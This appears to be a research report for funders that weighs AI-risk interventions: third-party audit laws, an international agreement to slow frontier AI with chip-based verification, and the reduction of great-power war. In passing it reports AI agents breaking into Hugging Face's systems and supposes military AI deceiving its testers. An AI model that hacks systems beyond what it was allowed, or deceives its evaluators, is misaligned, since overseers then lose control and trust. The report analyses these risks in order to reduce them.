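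Suppose, for illustration, that a well-designed law gives auditors adequate access in 80% of cases, that they then recognise the danger 20% of the time, report it truthfully 60% of the time, and that somebody then fixes it half the time. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance that the audit leads to a fix. Raising the chance of recognition by ten percentage points would increase that chance by half, while the same improvement in access would increase it by an eighth.

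### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best experimental evidence on truthful reporting comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where polluting plants used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In a trial described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to randomly divide 473 plants between the existing system and a reformed one. The reformed system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

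Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

The lesson about incentives applies well to AI audits. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors know that a developer that dislikes their report can hire a more lenient firm the next year. According to Keith, Utah legislators are already considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest. A state could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. SB 315 already charges developers for administering the law.

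Repeat measurements would be less useful in AI audits than in pollution audits. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two honest auditors can examine the same model and both miss that it is misaligned. The Gujarat trial also changed several features at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements. With only a handful of large developers and few qualified auditors, random assignment would also keep pairing the same auditors and developers.

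Better reports reduced pollution partly because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. In another experiment in the state, the same four economists found that making plants more than twice as likely to be inspected did little to improve compliance. The extra visits rarely uncovered the extreme polluters that the regulator was prepared to punish. A $3 million fine is a much weaker penalty than closure, so an Illinois audit would have to work mainly through publicity, investors or the developer's own alarm at the audit's findings.

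### Which bills pass

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Legislators dropped an audit requirement from its successor, SB 53, before it became law in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating its maximum fines down to a tenth of what the legislature had approved.

SB 315 moved through the legislature much more easily. Its sponsors announced it on 13 May 2026, the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Schweikert reports that amendments moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under it.

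Elsewhere, opposition from the federal government or the industry has had mixed results. A Utah bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the trade group CCIA had asked for a veto. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, but most did not concern catastrophic risk.

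This record suggests that a bill passes easily once the largest developers accept it, and that they accept bills that require little more than they already do. Money is therefore most likely to help pass the laws that reduce risk least, so p and s have to be estimated for the same law.

### Advocacy budgets and industry money

Published figures on lobbying cover AI policy or technology in general, so nobody can say how much either side spends on lobbying about audits. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Ordinary lobbying costs less; OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024,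 while Meta reported over $24 million on all subjects.

About 500 of the field's 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff work on governance or in other non-technical roles. At $250,000 each, they cost $125 million a year. If two fifths of them work on laws for frontier developers, which is a guess, that work costs $50 million a year.

The opponents' money does not belong in that total, because it affects tractability, not neglectedness. It lowers the advocates' chance of success but, up to a point, can make an extra dollar on their side more valuable. Economists often model a contest by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined spending. If advocates spend $50 million on a bill and opponents spend $150 million, the advocates have a 25% chance, and another $10 million raises it by 3.6 points to 28.6%. If the opponents spent only $5 million, the advocates would already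 have a 91% chance, and the extra $10 million would add 1.4 points. If the opponents spent $1 billion, it would add 0.9 points. The model ignores public opinion, though, and the 99 to 1 vote in the Senate suggests that money doesn't always buy many votes.

### Sharing the credit

Suppose five groups each spend $10 million on an audit law, and the law would have failed without any one of them. If the law reduces risk by 3 basis points, each group can truthfully say that its money made a difference of 3 basis points. The five claims add up to 15 basis points, although the combined $50 million reduced risk by only 3.

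If the other four will spend their money regardless, a funder deciding whether to join should still count the full 3 basis points, which is what p measures. If the funder's decision leads the others to join, the funder should subtract the good their $40 million could have done elsewhere from the benefit.

The Shapley value is one fair way to split the credit when judging past grants. It averages what each group adds when it joins, across every possible order of joining. Here, the law passes only once all five groups have joined, and each group is last in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a fifth of the credit. Each would also get a fifth if any one group could have won alone, even though an extra group would then have added nothing. The Shapley value is therefore a poor guide to where the next dollar should go.

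The vote on SB 315 was 110 to 0, so probably no single group determined whether it passed. The audit clause was less secure. Industry groups attacked it, the non-profit Secure AI defended it, and the House sponsor kept it after staff and legislators checked that suitable auditors existed. Whoever persuaded them to keep it may deserve a large share of the credit for the clause, but almost none for the rest of the Act.

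### Could a weak law block a stronger one?

Some industry lobbyists wanted Illinois to copy California and New York because three matching laws would amount to a national standard. According to WTOP News, legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Critics could reasonably fear that this standard will become permanent. Developers would pass yearly audits against rules they wrote themselves, legislators would think they had dealt with the problem, and opponents of real safety requirements would later argue that audits already exist. Auditors would have little reason to support a stricter checklist because they would already earn their living from the current one.

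The best reply is Illinois itself, whose legislature took the same template within months of New York's law and added the one requirement that both earlier states had left out. The Act also requires the state's emergency management agency to recommend any updates in a yearly report, beginning in 2029. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Shaw Local, described audits as "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability". Without audits, a state would have no trained auditors and no record of past failures on which to base stricter rules.

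Colorado shows that standards can also fall. Still, a state law that a later legislature can amend is less likely to become a ceiling than a federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules. The first version of the FRONTIER Act included such a ban, so a funder who worries about weak standards becoming permanent should care more about that clause than about the details of SB 315. Regulation might also push development to places with looser rules. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so moving an office would not be enough to escape them. Binding developers with no American customers would require an international agreement.

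### Values for the comparison

Since SB 315 has already passed, the intended change is a stronger law that takes effect in time, under which auditors do not depend on the developer for work and can test its models. All the values are illustrative. The central f is 50%, because most catastrophes from misaligned AI would probably begin at a large developer, but some would begin at a company outside the law's reach or in a government project. The central s is 5%, from the four steps above. The central p is 2%, roughly half the contest model's 3.6 percentage points, because the law may arrive too late or Congress may override it.

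| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (pathway share) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| s (effect size) | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| p (added probability) | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| Current spending per year | $200 million | $50 million | $15 million |
| Years to effect | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Reduction in risk, with R at 5% | 0.0005 basis points | 0.25 basis points | 4 basis points |

The delays reflect how slowly SB 315 takes effect. Illinois audits start 18 months after the signing, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. If a stronger law passed in 2028 with the same delay, its audits would start around the end of 2029.

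Two years of current spending at the central rate come to $100 million, so the increment adds 10%. It removes 0.1% of the pathway's risk, which implies a tractability of 0.01. At that tractability, doubling past spending would remove about 0.7% of the risk, equivalent to making the stronger law 14 percentage points more likely. That seems plausible for a campaign that can work on one federal bill and in several states.

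A funder could also spend the money on improving the existing audits. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because accountants lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers lack auditing experience. The $10 million would pay 20 people for two years to develop tests and train auditors, without depending on a vote. If SB 315 as it stands removes 2% of the pathway's risk, and this work has a 50% chance of making auditors 10% better at recognising danger, it would also be worth 0.25 basis points.

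## An international agreement to slow frontier AI development

A state law reaches only developers with customers in that state, and a country that slows its own developers gives foreign rivals time to catch up. An agreement between the main AI powers could solve both problems. It would also lower the risk more than the security measures or audit laws discussed so far, because people would have more time to find and fix misalignment in every frontier system. But the United States and China would both have to consent, and neither has agreed to slow down.

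### Proposals to pace or halt development

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can learn to control it. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress, which they say the world lacks (Fortune, 2026). They do not ask for an immediate slowdown.

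Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable versions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's.
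2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He does not want training to stop.

The second step may conflict with competition law, because companies that agree to delay their products look like a cartel. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter developers even from joint safety work that clearly benefits the public.

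On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits. One option, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), is to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

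Others want a halt. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 call by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for a ban on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar bill in Britain.

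A national ban would not bind other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Illinois law. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, since better methods could make a small amount of computing power dangerous.

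### What governments and companies have done since

On 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the US one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for the technology. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

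Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither the agreement nor Xi's statement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

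Trump had already rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump repeated that the winner of the race wins but also said the two countries could develop safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

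The Chinese objection has some basis. Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with strict limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Three days before the summit, the American government tightened its limits, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Such limits make it easier for American developers to slow down because they help preserve the American lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to see any slowdown as a way of locking in that lead.

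Companies are divided too. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI wrote on 30 November that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they pass successive levels of capability. They wanted shared standards so that caution would not put anyone at a disadvantage. But Amodei's speed limit drew immediate criticism from the industry, Phillips reports, and the next day Amazon released a large new model whose weights anyone can download and modify. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would still oppose a pause if every relevant country joined. A funder would want an answer, because a halt treaty would bring about such a pause.

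### Why developers trade safety for speed

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but that none can slow down alone without losing ground. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level.

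A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team values a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster. If e is 0, it values a rival's safe victory as much as its own.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of a safe rival is worth e × safety, so the gain is d × e × safety / μ. The cost is that the team's AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the cost is d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

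safety = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because teams then win mainly through skill rather than by skipping precautions.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of capability / (1 + e × (n − 1)), so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team, divided by e. A leader that was any more careful would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. These rules give the following probabilities of disaster when μ is 1:

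| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can reduce the risk, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

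If an enforceable minimum kept every team's safety level at 0.9 or above, none could gain by going lower, and the probability of disaster would be at most 10%. The model also suggests that inspectors should report whether a developer follows the rules, but not how close it is to its rivals.

The model assumes that each team knows how to make its system safer by going more slowly, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe. A slowdown lowers the risk of misalignment only if researchers use the time to learn how.

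### Checking compliance through chips and data centres

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how careful a developer is. Frontier training takes a lot of electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the data centres and their cooling equipment.

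A visible data centre might still be doing permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Governments track chips from the factory, so that they know who owns them and where they are.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on, in a form its owner cannot alter.
3. Developers keep records of their training runs.
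4. Inspectors retrieve records from a random sample of chips and check that they fit the declared runs.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. If a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for a banned run, inspecting 300 registered chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips used for the run. But the method fails if the country has unregistered chips.

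A small hidden stock of chips would not be much use at first. An H100 performs very roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, and 16 chips would need five years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. But if better methods cut the computing power needed by two thirds each year, an illustrative rate, then after two years the same 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in less than a year. Any limit on operations therefore has to fall over time.

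| Method | What it can show | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Where large data centres are | Governments and researchers already use them |
| Sales and customs records | Who bought chips | They exist, but smugglers evade them |
| Location checks on chips | Whether chips have moved | Early versions exist; no treaty uses them |
| Visits to data centres | How many chips there are and how they connect | Possible now, but no international inspectorate exists |
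| Records saved by chips | Whether a banned training run took place | Research designs |
| Evaluators inside companies | How developers train and use their models | Anthropic has started; access is incomplete |

Chip counts are least useful for enforcing the limit Amodei now emphasises, which is on how soon a developer may use a new model to design its successor. A developer that breaks this limit may be using the same chips in the same building as one that complies, so only someone inside the company could tell. thezvi writes that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If they are reluctant to show their work to evaluators they invited, they are unlikely to show it to inspectors who report to Beijing.

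Chips will also become harder to track as China builds its own. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but Trump has acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if America refuses to sell them. An agreement made soon could start from the records of a few suppliers, while a later one would depend more on China to report its own output.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress. It also wants national AI institutes to build the technical skills for verification. Chaver counted only 20 to 30 people contributing to this work.

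### How well treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential for making treaties in those fields more effective.

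The finding should lower estimates of s as well as p, since a signed agreement may change little. It does not show that an AI agreement would fail, because countries often sign treaties that require only what they already intended to do, and studies that average over many treaties can hide a few successes. The finding about enforcement also suggests that an AI agreement could use enforcement measures. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Members of an AI agreement could likewise refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out or cheated.

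The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can verify a difficult agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors visit its bases and watch one of its missile factories around the clock. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. An AI agreement that partly succeeded for about thirty years would achieve far more than Amodei is asking for.

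The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. Because they didn't know about this, countries that obeyed the treaty were less prepared than they would otherwise have been. Compliance is harder to check for biological weapons than for missiles, which are large and have only one purpose, because a laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. AI falls between the two, since data centres are as easy to find as missile bases but the work inside them is as hard to interpret as a laboratory's.

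### Why returns increase, and how preparation can pay off

An agreement would do little without a minimum set of members. If only American developers slowed down, their lead of about six and a half months over Chinese developers would cover at most about half of the extra year that Amodei wants. They might gain more time than that, because Chinese developers partly learn from American models and would have less to copy. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes, at least as a measure of how far China could push the frontier by itself. Even so, a slowdown of a year or two would probably require China's participation, and one of ten years certainly would.

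Work towards an agreement has increasing returns until the essential members have joined. If a working agreement needs American consent, Chinese consent and a way to verify compliance, and each has an independent 20% chance, the chance of getting all three is 0.8%. A project that doubles the chance of workable verification to 40% then adds 0.8 percentage points. If each government were 80% likely to agree, the same project would add 12.8 points, 16 times as much.

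It would be a mistake to wait until governments want an agreement before working on verification, because governments can change their minds within weeks but engineers need years to develop and test the equipment. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Political talks then stalled, largely over inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments, and in July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed on a ban in less than two weeks. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides had not agreed on inspections for them.

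Donors have paid for this kind of preparation before. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, funded a Harvard study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. After the failed coup of August 1991, the researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and within weeks Congress authorised up to $400 million to secure and dismantle the weapons. However, historians tend to remember such cases better than the many plans that no government used.

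Events in 2026 fit the same pattern. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Governments already knew how to set one up from the nuclear hotlines of the Cold War. They had no comparable design for verifying limits on AI development and announced no such limits.

Public opinion in the United States may create another opening. In one exit poll after the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, since voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Public anger about data centres makes it politically riskier for a president to refuse to discuss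 limits, though it is not enough by itself to produce a treaty with China.

### Values for the comparison

In this intervention, at least the United States and China would agree to slow frontier development by a year or two, with verification. All the values are illustrative. The central estimate of f is 80%, because nearly every pathway involves frontier systems, but some of the risk comes from secret projects and existing models. If full compliance and good use of the extra time would halve the pathway's risk, and the agreement would achieve 60% of that reduction in practice, s is 30%.

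The $10 million would pay 20 people for two years to build verification equipment, have American and Chinese engineers try to defeat it, and draft treaty terms. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a political window opens in time, a 5% chance that a workable plan is ready because of this work, and a 20% chance that governments then adopt the plan and would not have agreed without it. Multiplying the three gives a p of 0.2%.

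Nobody has published a total for current spending. The central figure assumes that 120 of the roughly 500 people in AI governance and other non-technical work focus on international agreements, at a cost of $250,000 each. The high column includes little more than verification work.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (pathway share) | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| s (effect size) | 5% | 30% | 60% |
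| p (added probability) | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Current spending per year | $100 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Years to effect | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Reduction in risk, with R at 5% | 0.001 basis points | 0.24 basis points | 3 basis points |

The agreement would remove 120 basis points of risk at the central values if it came about, compared with 30 for the security goal and 12.5 for the stronger audit law. The increment adds about 17% to two years of current spending, which is $60 million, and removes 0.06% of the pathway's risk. This implies a tractability of only about 0.004, a tenth of the figure for security and just over a third of the figure for audits.

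The estimate is most sensitive to the chance of a political window, which a funder can update as events unfold. A funder who thinks the incidents of 2026 have raised it from 20% to 60% would estimate a risk reduction of 0.72 basis points. If the next few meetings between Trump and Xi produce nothing on verification and public concern fades, 5% might be more realistic, and the estimate would fall to 0.06 basis points.

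## Reducing the risk of war between great powers

A war between the United States and China would probably end any agreement to slow AI, and even the fear of war could make both governments speed up AI development. Some funders therefore try to lower AI risk by making war less likely. This affects AI risk only indirectly, so they first need to estimate how much of that risk depends on war.

### How much of the risk depends on war

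The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea of an existential risk factor in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The contribution of such a factor to the total risk is

P(factor) × [P(catastrophe given the factor) − P(catastrophe without it)]

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war before the danger from AI has passed, and that such a war would raise the probability of an AI catastrophe from 4.5% to 7%. The overall probability of catastrophe, R, is then 20% × 7% + 80% × 4.5% = 5%. War accounts for 20% × 2.5 = 0.5 percentage points of R, or 50 basis points, so its pathway share f is 10%. Cutting the chance of war by one hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, lowers R by 0.5 basis points.

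Ord similarly guesses that about a tenth of existential risk over the next century would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight one another. But his estimate covers every source of risk, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so the fraction for AI alone could be different.

The difference inside the brackets should include only what war causes. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and war has no effect on AI. If progress is fast, the chance of war is 30% and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8%. If it is slow, the chances are 10% and 2%. Catastrophes will still be more common in futures with a war (6.5%) than in futures without one (4.6%), because fast progress makes both more likely. The formula would attribute almost 0.4 percentage points of risk to war, even though preventing the war would not reduce that risk. This error could affect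 the estimate in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* argues that rivalry over AI could start a war, since a government that expects a rival to pull far ahead may prefer to strike first.

Hostility can also raise the risk of an AI catastrophe without leading to war. The 80% chance of peace might consist of a 40% chance of a tense peace, in which the risk is 5.5%, and a 40% chance of a calm peace, in which it is 3.5%. R would still be 5%, but it would be 3.5% if a calm peace were certain, so war and tension together would account for 30% of R. No project could remove all the tension between great powers, but one might remove a little.

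### How war could make AI more dangerous

The best evidence is that disputes between great powers disrupt their joint work on other problems. China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 in protest at American actions over Taiwan. In the same year, after invading Ukraine, Russia reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), China also turned down arms-control talks in 2024 because of weapons sales to Taiwan. A dispute could also end the incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026. How much that would raise AI risk is much less clear, because officials from the two countries have done little joint work on AI safety that a dispute could interrupt.

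Tension also makes leaders more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American reconnaissance pilot strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He turned back in time, but the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, demanded to know whether the flight was a provocation. AI makes a new kind of accident possible. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company in a friendly country. Had they broken into a Chinese electricity company during a crisis over Taiwan, the Chinese government might well have blamed the American government.

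The argument that rivalry between states would hurry deployment is mostly theoretical. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, told 80,000 Hours that competition between states might lead them to deploy unsafe technology too early, and in the race model discussed earlier, greater enmity leads to fewer precautions. Weapons programmes offer historical parallels. The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986, and accidental releases from the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme killed dozens of people. However, armies have a strong reason to avoid AI that disobeys orders, as long as they can detect the problem.

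There is good evidence that rivals keep secrets, but not that this secrecy makes AI less safe. According to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, Soviet moderates during the Cold War had to rely on foreign contacts for basic figures on the two sides' forces. An army that found its AI systems deceiving their testers would probably not publish the discovery, so researchers elsewhere could repeat its mistakes.

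War could also lower the risk from misaligned AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so fighting there could delay frontier training for years and give researchers more time to work on alignment. If this effect were large enough, the difference in brackets would be negative. That seems unlikely, since both governments would put their remaining chips to military use, but the possibility is a good reason to include a very small f among the estimates.

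### How likely a great-power war is

80,000 Hours counts about two wars between great powers per century over the past 500 years. That rate suggests a risk of 2% a year and an 80% chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years. The other estimates below, all from 2023, adjust that rate or come from forecasters.

| Method | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, adjusted for a possible decline | Major great-power war | 2100 | 45% |
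| Forecasts on the website Metaculus | War with over 10 million deaths that involves much of the world | 2050 | 20% |
| Aggregated forecast | War between the United States and China | 2035 | 17% |
| Aggregated forecast | War between China and India | 2035 | 19% |
| Aggregated forecast | War between the United States and Russia with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 2050 | 20% |
| 80,000 Hours' overall judgement | Any great-power war | 2050 | About 33% |

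80,000 Hours converts the 45% by 2100 into 22% by 2050, but a constant yearly risk gives about 19%. The choice of which war to forecast makes a bigger difference. A border war between China and India would count as a great-power war but might not affect frontier AI, so the American–Chinese forecast is the most relevant. At a constant yearly risk, about 12 percentage points of that 17% still lie ahead at the end of 2026. The illustrative 20% covers a longer period and other wars.

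Scholars disagree about whether war has become rarer. According to *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* (Tse, 2018), the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since 1945 the Long Peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the idea. Those who think the change will last point to nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy, from under a tenth of countries in 1945 to about half today. Sceptics reply that the Cold War included several near misses, and that even at the earlier rate of great-power war, there was a 20% chance of 80 years without one.

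The long peace since 1945 should partly persuade someone who doubts that the risk of great power war has fallen. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the yearly risk stayed at 2% after 1945 or fell to 0.5%. Eighty years of peace had a 20% chance under the first theory and 67% under the second, so they should now give the second a probability of 77%. The chance of a war in the next 25 years is then about 18%, and half of that comes from the possibility that the risk never fell. Even people who believe it fell therefore have reason to take it seriously.

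### Unofficial diplomacy

Meetings between people from rival countries are the easiest thing for a donor to fund. In Track II diplomacy, academics, scientists and retired officials from these countries discuss policy without any power to negotiate. When serving officials join them, organisers call it Track 1.5. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 a session. $10 million would therefore pay for 33 to 100 sessions, probably more than the few organisers with access to decision-makers could run in two years.

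Participants learn what the other side fears and intends, then brief their own governments, which can check the information against satellite images and other intelligence. Much of this information comes from watching who attends and who defers to whom. Chinese delegates often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely at the bar. Chinese delegates gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan at American–Chinese talks on nuclear weapons that Founders Pledge helped to fund. Founders Pledge warns against taking such assurances at face value, since they may be false.

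The best-known success belongs to the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957. When inspections were holding up a ban on nuclear tests, participants proposed sealed seismic detectors that could tell explosions from earthquakes without foreign inspectors. President Kennedy's science adviser credited them with a breakthrough. The 1963 treaty did not use the detectors, but the proposal restarted stalled discussions. Pugwash's effect on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences is less clear. American scientists seem to have persuaded Soviet colleagues that such defences were dangerous, but Soviet leaders may have signed because they already doubted that the technology would work.

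Statistics add little to these stories. Founders Pledge cites a study by Tobias Böhmelt, who found that combining official and unofficial talks was 1.2 times as effective at mediating conflicts as official talks alone. It treats this as weak evidence because organisers may choose conflicts where the two sides are already ready to settle. It gives no weight to experiments in which contact between groups reduced prejudice, because students who share a room are a poor model for states with conflicting interests. Founders Pledge funds these dialogues and so has an interest in finding that they work, which makes its caution creditable.

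RAND found that mistrust between the United States and China was stifling the impact of unofficial talks, and recommended a new dialogue about how the two countries could coexist in the long term. David Santoro, head of the Pacific Forum, which organises unofficial talks, argues in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that they should lead to official talks and then support them, but never replace them.

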